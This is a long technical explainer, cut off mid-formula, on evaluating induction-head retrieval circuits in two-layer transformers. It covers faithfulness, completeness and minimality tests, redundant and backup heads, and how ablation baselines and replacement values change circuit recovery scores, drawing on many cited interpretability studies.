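# Completeness and redundancy in circuit explanations of two-layer transformer retrieval

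## How a two-layer transformer retrieves, and what is asked of a circuit

A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models, predicts what comes next in a text. It does this partly by retrieval. When a name or phrase occurs a second time, a transformer can look up what followed it the first time and predict the same continuation, even if the phrase never occurred in its training data. Two layers of attention, the operation that moves information from one place in the text to another, are enough for this lookup, so a two-layer model is the natural place to trace a retrieval from start to finish.

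Mechanistic interpretability is the field that does this tracing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes it as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour, and uses the two-layer lookup as a case study three times. Such work usually produces a circuit, which is a list of the model's parts, and the connections between them, that together perform one task. In a retrieval circuit, that task is a lookup. A proposed circuit needs evidence that the listed parts are enough (faithfulness), that none is missing (completeness), and that none is superfluous (minimality). Trained transformers often contain several parts that can do the same job, so a circuit can pass one of these tests and fail another. This would seldom happen if every job had exactly one part to do it.

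### From tokens to logits

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with a vector called its embedding. Each layer then adds something to the vector at each position in the sequence. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and compares it to a communication channel, because it performs no computation itself and layers affect one another only through what they add to it. What an early layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. The vectors also have many more dimensions than any one part of the model reads or writes, so a single vector can hold several pieces of information with little interference.

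In the simplest models, the parts that write to the stream are attention heads. Each layer has several heads, which read the same input, run in parallel, and add their outputs to the stream. Each head has two halves that researchers can study separately.

The query–key half sets where the head looks. At the current position i the head computes a query vector q(i), and at every position j up to and including i it computes a key vector k(j). The dot product of the two is the attention score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

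score(i, j) = q(i) · k(j)

weight(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / Σₘ exp(score(i, m)), with m running over all positions up to i

The output–value half determines what the head copies. The head multiplies the vector at each position j by a fixed matrix, scales the result by weight(i, j), and sums the results at position i. A head with nearly all its weight on one position therefore copies some features of that position's vector to position i.

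After the last layer, a final matrix converts each position's vector into one number per vocabulary token, the token's logit. A softmax over the logits gives the predicted probabilities. Training lowers the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Studies of circuits often use the margin instead, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen competitor.

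Besides attention layers, full-size language models have multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which transform each position's vector separately. These models also rescale vectors between layers, which is called layer normalisation. Elhage and colleagues left out the MLPs and ignored the rescaling. In the resulting attention-only model, every logit is a sum of contributions from identifiable paths.

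### The lookup, step by step

Given the five-token input C A B D A, a model capable of retrieval should predict B, because B followed the first A.

In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before it and writes that earlier token's identity into the stream. The vector at position 3, which began as an encoding of B, now also holds a record of A. This record is the address of position 3. An address is information written at a position that lets a later head find that position by its content. Papers often call it the key, after the vector that the second-layer head computes from it. An address head is any first-layer head that writes all or part of an address, and the previous-token head is the most common kind.

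| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | C | A | B | D | A |
| Address after the first layer | none | C | A | B | D |
| Matches a query for A? | no | no | yes | no | no |

In the second layer, a retrieval head at position 5 forms its query from the current token, A, and compares it with every address. Only position 3 matches, so the head puts its weight there and copies the token at that position, B, which raises B's logit. Elhage and colleagues named this kind of retrieval head the induction head. Because the addresses are displaced by one place, the head matches on one token and copies the token that follows it.

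In a longer input, the matching position needs a higher score relative to the others to receive the same attention weight. Suppose the match scores 6 and every other position scores 0. With five tokens, the attention weight on the matching position is e⁶/(e⁶ + 4), or about 0.99. With 200 tokens, it is e⁶/(e⁶ + 199), or about 0.67.

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) defined an induction head by two measurements on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token (prefix matching), and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). Random tokens make the test stringent because knowing which words tend to occur together doesn't help predict them. But the definition covers only the second-layer head. A head can meet it even if no one has found the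 first-layer heads that write the information it uses to locate those tokens, so finding an induction head isn't enough to identify a retrieval circuit.

The two-step mechanism is well supported in small models. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a model with one head per layer to label an item from a list of item–label pairs, and identified the lookup directly from the weights. The dominant weights in the first layer made each position attend to the one before it. Those in the second layer compared the current token with what the first layer had fetched. They then built a simplified version of the task in which 19 numbers describe the whole course of training. Three of these numbers were enough to form the lookup, one each for looking back, matching and copying.

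In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026) obtained the same pair of heads from a task that uses random vectors instead of words, with one vector correlated with the query. The two kinds of head appeared just as the loss dropped. When they froze the attention layers and retrained only the input and output embeddings, the model quickly learned a task with handwritten characters, which suggests that the circuit does not depend on particular tokens.

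One layer is not enough at practical width, because when a single-layer head computes the key at position 3, the vector there encodes only B, so the key cannot match a query for A. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* that in a one-layer model that solves the task, the product of the number of heads, the vector width and the bits of precision must grow at least in proportion to the input length. Two layers can solve it with a constant number of heads, constant width, and precision that grows only with the logarithm of the length.

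Papers number the layers differently. Gonon and colleagues count from 0, so their "Layer 1" holds the induction heads, while *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) counts from 1, so its "Layer 1" holds the previous-token heads. The terms "first layer" and "second layer" avoid this confusion.

### Where the address enters the score

Since first-layer heads add their outputs to the stream, the score of a second-layer head splits exactly into pieces. Write e(j) for the embedding at position j and oₕ(j) for what first-layer head h adds there. The second-layer head multiplies the sum of these vectors by its key matrix, W_K, to get its key. Leaving normalisation aside,

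score(i, j) = q(i) · W_K e(j) + Σₕ q(i) · W_K oₕ(j)

The first piece is the direct term, which depends on the token at position j. The next pieces are one term for each first-layer head, and an address enters through these terms. In the textbook lookup, the previous-token head's term is large when the token before j equals the token at i, and the other terms hardly matter. Elhage and colleagues call this route key composition, or K-composition, because a first-layer head helps make the key of a second-layer head.

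Softmax weights depend only on differences between scores, so a head's term has no effect on them if it is the same at every position j, however large it is. An address head therefore affects the weights through the variation of its term across positions, and the size of what it writes is, by itself, weak evidence of its effect.

The query q(i) also comes from the stream, so one can split it in the same way. With eight heads in the first layer, the key and query each have nine pieces, and the full expansion has 81 terms. A first-layer head can also alter what a second-layer head copies, or act on the logits directly. Singh and colleagues tested the direct route in a two-layer attention-only model that labelled images from examples in its input. They held the second layer's attention weights and value vectors at their normal settings and removed the first-layer heads' outputs. Accuracy fell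 by 0.01 percentage points, to 99.98%, so the first layer in that model contributed to accuracy almost entirely through the second.

The formula allows an address to draw on more than one head. Elhage and colleagues at first reported that the induction heads of their two-layer model drew on one first-layer head. After finding a bug in their code, they published a correction reporting that two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) also reports longer addresses, which let a head match on more than one preceding token, in models trained on Markov chains.

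### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the formal definitions while studying how GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model from OpenAI, completes sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. Each sentence stops just before the recipient's name. If John gives something to Mary, the right answer is Mary, and the margin is Mary's logit minus John's. The paper proposed a circuit of 26 heads and defined criteria for judging it. These criteria refer only to a model M, a circuit C inside it and a score F, so they apply to a two-layer model without change.

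F is the average margin over the task's inputs. F(M) is the intact model's score. To get F(C), the researcher ablates everything outside the circuit, which means replacing each output there with a value that carries no information about the current input. Wang and colleagues used each head's average output on similar sentences with unrelated names. M∖K is the model with the parts in K ablated, and C∖K is the circuit with those same parts ablated.

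A circuit is faithful if

|F(M) − F(C)| is small.

In plain words, the circuit alone scores about as well as the whole model.

It is complete if, for every subset K of C,

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small.

Circuit and model must still agree after the same damage to both.

It is minimal if, for every part v of C, there is some set K of other parts of C for which

|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

Each part has to matter at least once, though perhaps only after other parts have gone.

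Wang and colleagues explain the need for all three with a model that runs two identical circuits in parallel and succeeds if either works. Suppose each path consists of one address head and one retrieval head, and the margin is 4 when at least one path is intact and 0 otherwise. A researcher who finds only the first path has a perfectly faithful circuit, since F(M) and F(C) are both 4. But if K is that first path, removing K leaves the circuit with nothing and a score of 0, while the model still has its second path and scores 4. This gap of 4 shows that the circuit is incomplete.

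Adding the second path makes the circuit complete, but removing any one of the four heads now leaves the margin at 4, so each head looks useless on its own. The definition of minimality handles this by letting "some set K" be removed first. If K is the second path, removing either head in the first path then drops the margin from 4 to 0. Without that clause, a minimality test would reject every head in a duplicated mechanism.

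The definition of completeness contains two simpler tests as special cases. When K is empty, it reduces to faithfulness. When K is the whole circuit, it compares the fully ablated model with the model minus the circuit, so performance on the task should collapse once the circuit is removed. Some researchers use only this removal test and call it completeness. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this, citing the concern that a small sample of subsets K gives an unreliable estimate.

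The removal test is easier to run but much weaker. In a model with one previous-token head and one induction head, the previous-token head passes by itself because the lookup fails without it, even though it cannot retrieve anything alone. When a paper reports a completeness score, the reader has to check which of the two tests produced the score.

None of the three definitions fixes how small is small or how large is large, and every F depends on the replacement value.

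### Redundant, distributed and backup heads

Whether the criteria give the same result for a circuit depends largely on how its heads divide the work. Redundant heads do the same job at the same time, so removing one has little effect. When a job is distributed, each head contributes a part, and removing one loses at least that part. A backup head has little effect in the intact model but takes over when another head is removed.

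Chen and colleagues borrow terms from logic circuits for some of these cases. Redundant heads form an OR gate, where any one input is enough. Distributed heads form an ADDER gate if their contributions sum, or an AND gate if the result needs all of them. The previous-token head and the induction head form an AND gate.

The margins below are invented, for two heads a and b in a model with an intact margin of 4.

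| Arrangement | Margin without a | Margin without b | Margin without both | What b does in the intact model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 3.9 | 3.9 | 0 | the same job as a |
| Distributed, contributions add | 2 | 2 | 0 | half the job |
| Distributed, all parts needed | 0 | 0 | 0 | a part that is useless alone |
| b is a backup for a | 3.8 | 4 | 0 | next to nothing |

The redundant pair and the backup pair have nearly the same margins. To tell them apart, a researcher has to compare b's output before and after removing a. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a comparison of this kind to define a backup as a head whose ablation has a larger effect once the primary heads are gone. The paper also proves that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant head by any measurement that treats heads one at a time in the intact model.

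The two-layer design limits where backups can occur. Second-layer heads all read the same residual stream, and none reads another's output, so in an attention-only model, removing one retrieval head cannot change what another writes. A retrieval head can change its behaviour only in response to damage in the first layer.

The line between redundant and distributed is less firm than the table suggests, partly because of the softmax. Suppose two address heads each add 3 to the score of the matching position, for a total of 6. In the five-token input, losing one head lowers the weight on that position from 0.99 to 0.83, so the pair looks redundant. The same pair looks distributed in the 200-token input, where losing one head lowers the weight from 0.67 to 0.09.

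The choice of score can also make heads look redundant when their contributions add up. Singh and colleagues found several induction heads with additive contributions, yet ablating any one of them except the strongest left accuracy almost unchanged. Accuracy falls only when a wrong answer overtakes the right one, but the margin between them can shrink long before that. Singh and colleagues warn that ablating single heads may lead researchers to dismiss heads that do perform the function.

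The term "backup" is contested because it suggests a head that switches on when needed. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much apparent takeover is not real. In four language models judging true and false statements, they weakened a signal gradually instead of deleting it. Of 81 downstream components, 52 were counterweights, meaning that they counteract the signal in the intact model and do so proportionally less as it weakens. In the GPT-2 small circuit that Wang and colleagues described, seven of the ten heads the method could test behaved this way. A head whose effect grows after damage does matter to the damaged model, but it may already have been counteracting the signal in the intact one.

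## Choosing the score, the baseline and the replacement value

The claim that a circuit "recovers 90 percent" of a model's performance depends on the score, the baseline that counts as zero, and the value that replaces each ablated output. Different choices can give very different percentages for the same circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues had proposed for GPT-2 small. The original procedure gave 87 percent, while reasonable variants gave results from below 0 to above 100 percent. They also compared the procedures of seven published circuit studies and found that no two were the same.

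### The recovery fraction

With F(M) and F(C) as before, let F(∅) be the score with the circuit ablated as well as everything outside it. The recovery fraction is

R(C) = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

The fraction is 0 when the circuit does no better than an empty one and 1 when it matches the intact model. It falls below 0 when the circuit does worse than an empty one, and exceeds 1 when the omitted parts were, on balance, hurting performance. The formula also works for loss, where lower is better, because the numerator and denominator both change sign. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026), a study of refusal and sycophancy in language models, calls a circuit faithful if it recovers at least 85 percent, and reports values above 100 percent without capping them. A circuit that exceeds 100 percent also departs from the model's behavior, so capping the value would hide an error.

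The baseline F(∅) matters as much as the circuit's own score. Suppose the intact margin is 4 and the circuit's margin is 3. If the fully ablated model has a margin of 0, the circuit recovers 75 percent. The same circuit recovers 50 percent if the ablated model's margin is 2, and 80 percent if it is −1.

Studies set the baseline in different ways. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) ablates every part of the model. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* uses a corrupted run. In some experiments, that run has a different instruction in the prompt. In the sycophancy experiments, it changes only one component of the activations, setting it to its value under a matched negative instruction. When a circuit is tested, everything outside it takes its activations from the corrupted run, so the baseline is exactly the score of an empty circuit. Wang and colleagues divided F(C)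 by F(M), which amounts to a baseline of 0 regardless of the ablated model's score. Causal scrubbing, a stricter test, has its own baseline.

A circuit's score can be too high if the baseline run replaces components that the circuit run always leaves in place. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), the circuit run replaces only neurons in the later MLP layers and keeps every attention head, while the baseline run replaces all heads and all neurons. A circuit containing no neurons could then score above 0, because the attention heads still work.

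Some percentages describe a single head rather than a circuit. In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported tests on two-layer attention-only models. Scherlis replaced one head's attention with an idealised pattern and measured how much of the increase in loss from ablating that head the pattern recovered. Exact previous-token attention recovered 99 percent for the previous-token head. For the induction head, attending to the first token and to exact matches recovered about 65 percent, and also allowing matches on two preceding tokens added 10 percentage points. When another head does the same job, ablating one head increases the loss only slightly, and dividing by that small increase makes the percentage unstable.

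A circuit's score can also depend on how a researcher averages over prompts. Suppose the intact model's margins on two prompts are 8 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 4 and 1. Dividing the average margins gives 62 percent. Taking a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives 525 percent, because the circuit scores 1,000 percent on the second prompt. Wang and colleagues divided the averages. Miller and colleagues averaged the percentages instead and got a substantially higher result, with single prompts reaching tens of thousands of percent. Large errors can cancel and produce a good average, so a report should also give the spread across prompts.

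### Loss, accuracy, margin and divergence

Four heads in the second layer of an imaginary model make a two-way choice. They add 4, 2, 1 and 1 to the margin, on every prompt, and an ablated head adds nothing. The intact margin is therefore 8. When there are only two possible answers, the probability of the right one is 1/(1 + e^−m) for a margin m, and the loss is

loss = ln(1 + e^−m)

The table also gives the divergence of the circuit's output from the intact model's. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which sums p(t) · ln(p(t)/q(t)) over the possible answers t, where p is the intact model's probability and q is the circuit's. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical. At a margin of 0, the model performs at chance, which is 50 percent accuracy.

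| Heads kept | Margin | Probability of right answer | Loss | Divergence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.690 | 50% |
| head 4 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.311 | 100% |
| head 1 | 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.016 | 100% |
| all four | 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0 | 100% |

Head 1 alone recovers (0.693 − 0.018)/(0.693 − 0.0003) of the loss, or 97.4 percent. It also recovers 50 percent of the margin and all of the accuracy. Head 4 alone recovers only 12.5 percent of the full set's margin, yet it recovers 54.8 percent of the loss and all of the accuracy.

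| Recovery fraction | Margin | Probability | Loss | Divergence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| head 4 alone | 12.5% | 46.2% | 54.8% | 55.0% | 100% |
| head 1 alone | 50% | 96.5% | 97.4% | 97.6% | 100% |

The two scores differ because the loss saturates. Raising the margin from 0 to 4 removes 0.675 of loss, but raising it from 4 to 8 removes only another 0.018, because the model already assigns nearly all the probability to the correct answer. If every contribution were ten times smaller, the intact margin would be 0.8, and head 1 would recover 56 percent of the loss and 50 percent of the margin, so the two scores would nearly agree. Loss and margin therefore differ most on easy tasks, which researchers tend to choose for circuit work because the model does them reliably.

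The loss score of 97.4 percent and the margin score of 50 percent are both valid. The loss measures how well head 1 predicts the answer, but it barely reflects the absence of the three other working heads. The margin is therefore the better measure of how much of the mechanism is still missing, and the safer one to use when searching for redundant heads.

The margin compares only two tokens, so a circuit can restore it in full while giving most of the probability to a third token. KL divergence detects this because it covers the whole output distribution. It also counts any difference from the intact model's output as an error, so a circuit that raises the margin from 8 to 12 has a margin recovery of 150 percent and a divergence above 0.

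Published comparisons show the same disagreement between scores. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) traced where GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, recalls facts about a named subject. The relative weight of the subject's last token was 4.33 by probability and 1.22 by logit difference with one way of corrupting the prompt, and 1.74 and 0.77 with another. The paper also argues that scoring by probability can miss heads that work against the right answer. The four-head model shows why, since raising the margin from 8 to 9 adds only 0.0002 to the probability.

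*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends computing several scores and trusting the logit difference most when they conflict. It adds that the choice matters less when a researcher only wants to confirm a circuit, since all scores should then agree. The four-head example is an exception, because head 1 would pass as the whole circuit on loss and accuracy but fail on the margin.

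### What to put in place of an ablated output

Ablating a head replaces its output with another value, which still affects later layers. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson) separates two kinds of damage that can result. Deletion, which an ablation is supposed to measure, is the loss of the information the head carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value, which may indicate a different input or be so inconsistent with the other heads' outputs that later layers receive a combination that never occurred in training.

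Suppose that on every prompt under study, a head's output along one direction is 5 plus a term that is +1 when the answer is Mary and −1 when it is John. On ordinary text, the output along that direction averages 0.5. The answer to the current prompt is Mary, so the intact output is 6.

| Replacement | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | removes the answer and the shared part |
| Mean over ordinary text | 0.5 | removes the answer and most of the shared part |
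| Mean over matched prompts | 5 | removes only the answer |
| Resampling from a matched prompt | 4 or 6 | removes the answer, and half the time supplies the wrong one |
| Optimal ablation | whichever constant costs least | removes the answer with the least side damage |

Zero is the simplest replacement value, but there is no reason to assume it is neutral for a head. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) makes this point, then repeats its main experiments with means as the replacement values. If a head always outputs 5 and later layers rely on that, zeroing the head breaks them even though the 5 carries no information about the answer. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Niels and Iván describe an extreme case in which one node does the whole task and two others output constants of +1 and −1, which cancel. Zeroing either constant alone ruins the result, but resampling it does no harm because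 its output is the same on every input.

Whether the constant part belongs in the circuit depends on how the researcher defines the task. Miller and colleagues show this with a two-layer model compiled from a program, so the correct circuit was known. The model outputs the fraction of preceding characters that are x's. One of its connections carries only positional information, which is the same for every input, so the connection is necessary under zero ablation but not under resampling. Three automatic search methods had seemed to fail on this model because an earlier study scored circuits found by resampling against a reference circuit that assumed zero ablation. With a matching reference circuit and edge-level versions of the methods, all three recovered the circuit perfectly. Miller and colleagues similarly suggest zero ablation for GPT-2 small if the circuit should explain why the model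 outputs a name at all, and mean ablation if it only has to explain how the model picks the right name.

A mean replacement value depends on which examples are averaged. Wang and colleagues took a separate mean at each token position, using about seven sentences per template. Miller and colleagues found that the circuit's score rose steadily as the average included more sentences. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* also averages by position, using problems held out from the evaluation.

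Resampling is often a harsher test than mean replacement, partly because loss is not linear in the margin. Suppose head 1 of the four-head model stays in place and the substitutes for the other heads add either +2 or −2 to the margin, with equal chance. The average margin is still 4, as with mean replacement, but the average loss is 0.065 instead of 0.018, because loss rises more when the margin drops by 2 than it falls when the margin grows by 2. A score that is linear in the margin would not show this difference. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) treats mean replacement as a strictly weaker test than substituting any value the part takes during pretraining, and found the stronger test much harder to pass. It still used means, partly because they gave much more complete circuits than activation patching, which inserts activations from a different input.

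Optimal ablation replaces each ablated part with a constant, which carries no information about the input. Li and Janson train the constant to minimise the damaged model's loss, measured against the intact model's predictions. No substitute chosen independently of the input can do better on average, because any such substitute is a mixture of constants, and the best constant does at least as well as the mixture. On the task of Wang and colleagues, the loss from ablating the median head or MLP layer of GPT-2 small was 11 percent as large under optimal ablation as under zero ablation, 18 percent as large as under resampling, and 33 percent as large as under mean ablation. Li and Janson conclude that spoofing accounts for most of what the older methods measure.

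A practical drawback of the method is that the best constants depend on which other parts are missing. Each new circuit therefore needs new constants, and a completeness test that removes many subsets K would need a new round of training for each subset. The constants are also fitted, so a fair test evaluates them on held-out prompts.

Some results depend little on the replacement value. Gong and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's heads by how likely they were to be backups, replacing ablated heads' outputs with zeros, means, resampled outputs, or random noise with matching mean and spread. Their method, which measures each head after the primary heads have been removed, scored between 0.941 and 0.974 across these replacements, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking heads by ablating them one at a time in the intact model scored between 0.603 and 0.753, so the replacement value affected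 this method far more.

### Holding the second layer's attention fixed

In a two-layer model, removing a first-layer head can change both where second-layer heads attend and what they copy. Olsson and colleagues distinguish two procedures. A full ablation replaces the head's output with zeros and lets everything downstream change. A pattern-preserving ablation runs the model twice. The first run leaves the model intact and records every head's attention weights. The second run zeroes the chosen head's output but fixes all attention weights at their recorded values, so the ablation can affect only the content that later heads copy.

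For an address head, the two procedures give opposite results. In the earlier input C A B D A, the address head marks position 3 with A, and the retrieval head gives that position a score of 6 and the others 0. Suppose the retrieval head adds 4 times its attention weight to the logit of each token it attends to, and copies only the token, not the address. The margin below is B's logit minus D's.

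| Treatment of the address head | Weight on B | Weight on D | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.99 | 0.002 | 3.95 |
| Zeroed, full ablation | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Output taken from the input C B A D A | 0.002 | 0.99 | −3.95 |
| Zeroed, attention held fixed | 0.99 | 0.002 | 3.95 |

With a full ablation, every position gets the same score and the lookup fails. With attention held fixed, the retrieval head still attends to B because the recorded weights already contain the result of the match, so the address head appears to do nothing. The third row shows a clear example of spoofing. The substitute input has an A just before position 4, so position 4 receives the address A and the retrieval head copies D with high confidence.

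For a retrieval head, by contrast, both procedures remove the same thing and the margin falls to 0 either way, because no attention layer comes after it in a two-layer attention-only model. Pattern-preserving ablation is therefore well suited to dividing credit among retrieval heads but unsuited to finding address heads. Olsson and colleagues also point out that each head acts linearly when attention is frozen, so in an attention-only model the ablation subtracts exactly the logit terms that involve that head, apart from rescaling by layer normalisation. All the ablation results in their main comparison of models come from this procedure, so a small effect there is not evidence against a head being an address head.

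*Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) tried both full and pattern-preserving ablation, found similar results, and reported those from pattern-preserving ablation. Whether the two agree depends on which heads a study removes. Comparing them is useful because a first-layer head that matters only under full ablation works mainly by influencing where later heads attend, as an address head does.

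### The reference value in a larger retrieval circuit

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) gives the clearest demonstration that a replacement value can decide whether a test works. Gao and Gao studied Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which have 3 to 4 billion parameters. Each prompt lists up to twelve sentences with labels, such as "foo" after pleasant sentences and "bar" after unpleasant ones, and ends with a sentence that the model has to label. Since the labels are arbitrary, the model must look up how the prompt used them.

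Gao and Gao describe a mechanism with the same two steps as the two-layer lookup, spread over the 28 to 36 layers of these models. About twenty heads in the middle layers, which they call writers, write the class of each sentence into the label that follows it, as that label's address. About ninety heads in the upper layers, called readers, compare the class of the final sentence with these addresses and copy the matching labels. Other heads detect repeated labels, encode the final sentence's class, or pass the readers' result on to the logits, and about two dozen "brakes" suppress the most recently seen label.

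The margin is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label, measured in nats (natural-log units). A margin of 2 nats makes the correct label about seven times as likely as the other. For single-token labels, the margin equals the difference between their logits.

The test of the circuit in Qwen3-4B kept 67 named heads and the late MLP layers and replaced the outputs of all other heads, but only at the last position, where the model produces its answer. All earlier positions ran normally, so the addresses were already in place. The test therefore covers how the model reads the addresses, and separate experiments cover how it writes them.

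They first replaced the other heads with their means over natural text. The 67 named heads then did no better than a random set of the same size, or than no heads at all. Before the second test, they added 12 heads from a further search, for a total of 79. In that test, they took the replacement values from matched prompts, which use the same pair of labels. The table gives margins in nats for two kinds of arbitrary label, rare words and symbols. The margins for the second test are the intact margin minus the reported losses.

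| Reference and heads kept | Rare-word labels | Symbol labels |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | about 1.14 | 0.55 |
| Natural-text mean, 67 named heads | −0.79 | −0.88 |
| Natural-text mean, random heads | −0.83 | −0.79 |
| Natural-text mean, no heads | −0.82 | −0.81 |
| Matched resampling, 79 heads | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Matched resampling, random heads | 0.16 | −0.10 |
| Matched resampling, no heads | 0.19 | −0.14 |

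The two tests use different head sets as well as different references, so the rows are best compared within each test. With natural-text means, the three rows score almost the same, and the named heads score lowest on symbol labels. With matched references, the named heads score clearly higher than both controls. Gao and Gao attribute the failure to the natural-text means being 2.5 times further from the heads' actual outputs than the means over the task's own prompts. Replacing the outputs of about a thousand heads with such values put the last position in a state the late layers had never processed, and no choice of 67 heads could correct it.

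They summarise the second result as keeping about 60 percent of the margin on both kinds of label, but the exact figure depends on the formula. Dividing the circuit's margin by the intact model's gives 59 percent for rare words and 49 percent for symbols. The recovery fraction, with the no-heads run as its baseline, gives 51 percent for rare words and 59 percent for symbols. The order reverses because the no-heads run has a positive margin on rare words and a negative one on symbols.

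Matching the substitute prompts took more care than expected. The data stored each prompt several times in a row with different labels, and the first resampling control took its substitute from the next prompt in the list. For symbol labels, the next prompt had the same sentences with another invented pair of labels in the same arrangement, so the substitute supplied the right answer. The circuit seemed to beat the intact model by 0.49 nats, but with a properly matched substitute it fell 0.28 nats short. In another set of prompts, the next entry had the two labels swapped, so the substitute supplied the wrong answer. The same mistake could therefore make a circuit's score too high or too low, and only checking the contents of the substitute prompts could show which.

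### Random heads and fresh prompts

Gao and Gao could tell that the reference had failed because they had also tested random heads. On its own, a low score for the 67 named heads would have looked like a sign of a bad circuit. A random control should have the same number of heads as the circuit, drawn from the same layers, because removing heads does more damage in some layers than in others. In Qwen3-4B, removing twenty readers lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, while removing twenty random heads from the same layers changed it by 0.02.

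Removing random heads can also harm performance. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) removed the five strongest induction heads from each of several models, which eliminated between 3.6 and 63.7 percent of the benefit from repetition on repeated blocks of random tokens. The paper also compared larger groups of heads with random controls. In GPT-Neo, removing the controls eliminated 63.5 percent of the benefit when they were matched by size and 97.1 percent when they were matched by layer. When a control has this much effect, even a large effect from removing the chosen heads gives little information about them. In Pythia-2.8B, one group contained 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, and the paper found no layer-matched control that did not overlap with it.

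Small models reach that limit quickly. If a layer has eight heads and the circuit uses four of them, only one set of four contains none of the circuit's heads. With twelve heads in the layer, as in the small models of Olsson and colleagues, there are 70 such sets, and a researcher can test all of them instead of drawing a sample.

Beating random sets is also easy for a retrieval circuit. If retrieval depends only on one address head and one retrieval head in a model with eight heads per layer, a random pair with one head from each layer has a 1 in 64 chance of containing both. Almost any set that includes the two will beat the average control, however many other heads it lacks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size. Every circuit outranked all of its controls, so the comparison can rule out an accident but cannot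 show which circuit is better.

Choosing heads and testing them on the same prompts inflates the result. Suppose eight heads have no effect and each measurement has random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 nats. The largest of the eight measurements will average about 0.14 nats, so a researcher who picks that head will think it has an effect. On new prompts, its expected measurement is 0. Gao and Gao therefore chose each set of heads on one draw of prompts and took their main figures from a fresh draw.

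*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) includes the search in its control by exchanging labels within pairs of examples, repeating the entire selection procedure, and checking whether the real effect is unusual compared with the results. According to the paper, passing this test does not show that a set of heads is minimal or unique. The paper also measures the same fixed set of heads under removal and two kinds of patching to show how much the effect depends on the replacement.

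## Keeping only the circuit and measuring what it recovers

After choosing a score, a baseline and a replacement value, a researcher can test a proposed retrieval circuit by running it alone and computing its recovery fraction. A low fraction means the explanation leaves out something the model uses. The researcher can then restore ablated parts a few at a time and add those that raise the score to the explanation.

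Whole heads are often too coarse a unit for this test. A first-layer head can feed the query, key and value of every second-layer head, and it can also feed the logits directly. To test an explanation in which only one of these routes matters, the researcher computes the first-layer head's output on both the real input and a substitute input, then sends the real output along that route and the substitute output along all the others. The unit of the test is then a connection, which researchers often call an edge.

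An attention-only model with two layers of 8 heads has 257 such connections. The token embedding has 24 connections to the queries, keys and values of the first-layer heads. The embedding and the eight first-layer heads have 216 connections to the queries, keys and values of the second-layer heads. The last 17 run from the embedding and the 16 heads to the logits. Two retrieval heads receive 54 of these connections. The textbook lookup needs only three for each head: the token embedding to the query, the previous-token head to the key, and the token embedding to the value. This implies that a researcher can ablate the other 48 without harm.

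### A baseline for two induction heads

In 2022, researchers at Redwood Research tested this claim on a language model of that size. Their method, causal scrubbing, starts from a hypothesis about which parts of a computation matter and replaces every input the hypothesis treats as irrelevant with a value from another text. If the hypothesis is right, the model should predict as well as before. The team first rewrote the model in a mathematically equivalent form that gave each connection its own input, so the test amounted to resampling ablation of the connections outside the hypothesis.

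They found the heads by looking at attention patterns. On a short text that repeats the name Dursley, two second-layer heads attended to the token that had followed the previous occurrence of the current token. One first-layer head mostly attended to the previous token, though on some tokens it attended to the current token or to the start of the text. They took this to be the previous-token head.

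The score was the loss on selected tokens from a collection of web text. To choose them, the team compared two simple ways of predicting that token B follows token A. One uses only p, the frequency with which B follows A in the whole collection. The other adjusts p for what has already happened in the passage:

log-odds of B after A = ln(p / (1 − p)) + β(m − n)

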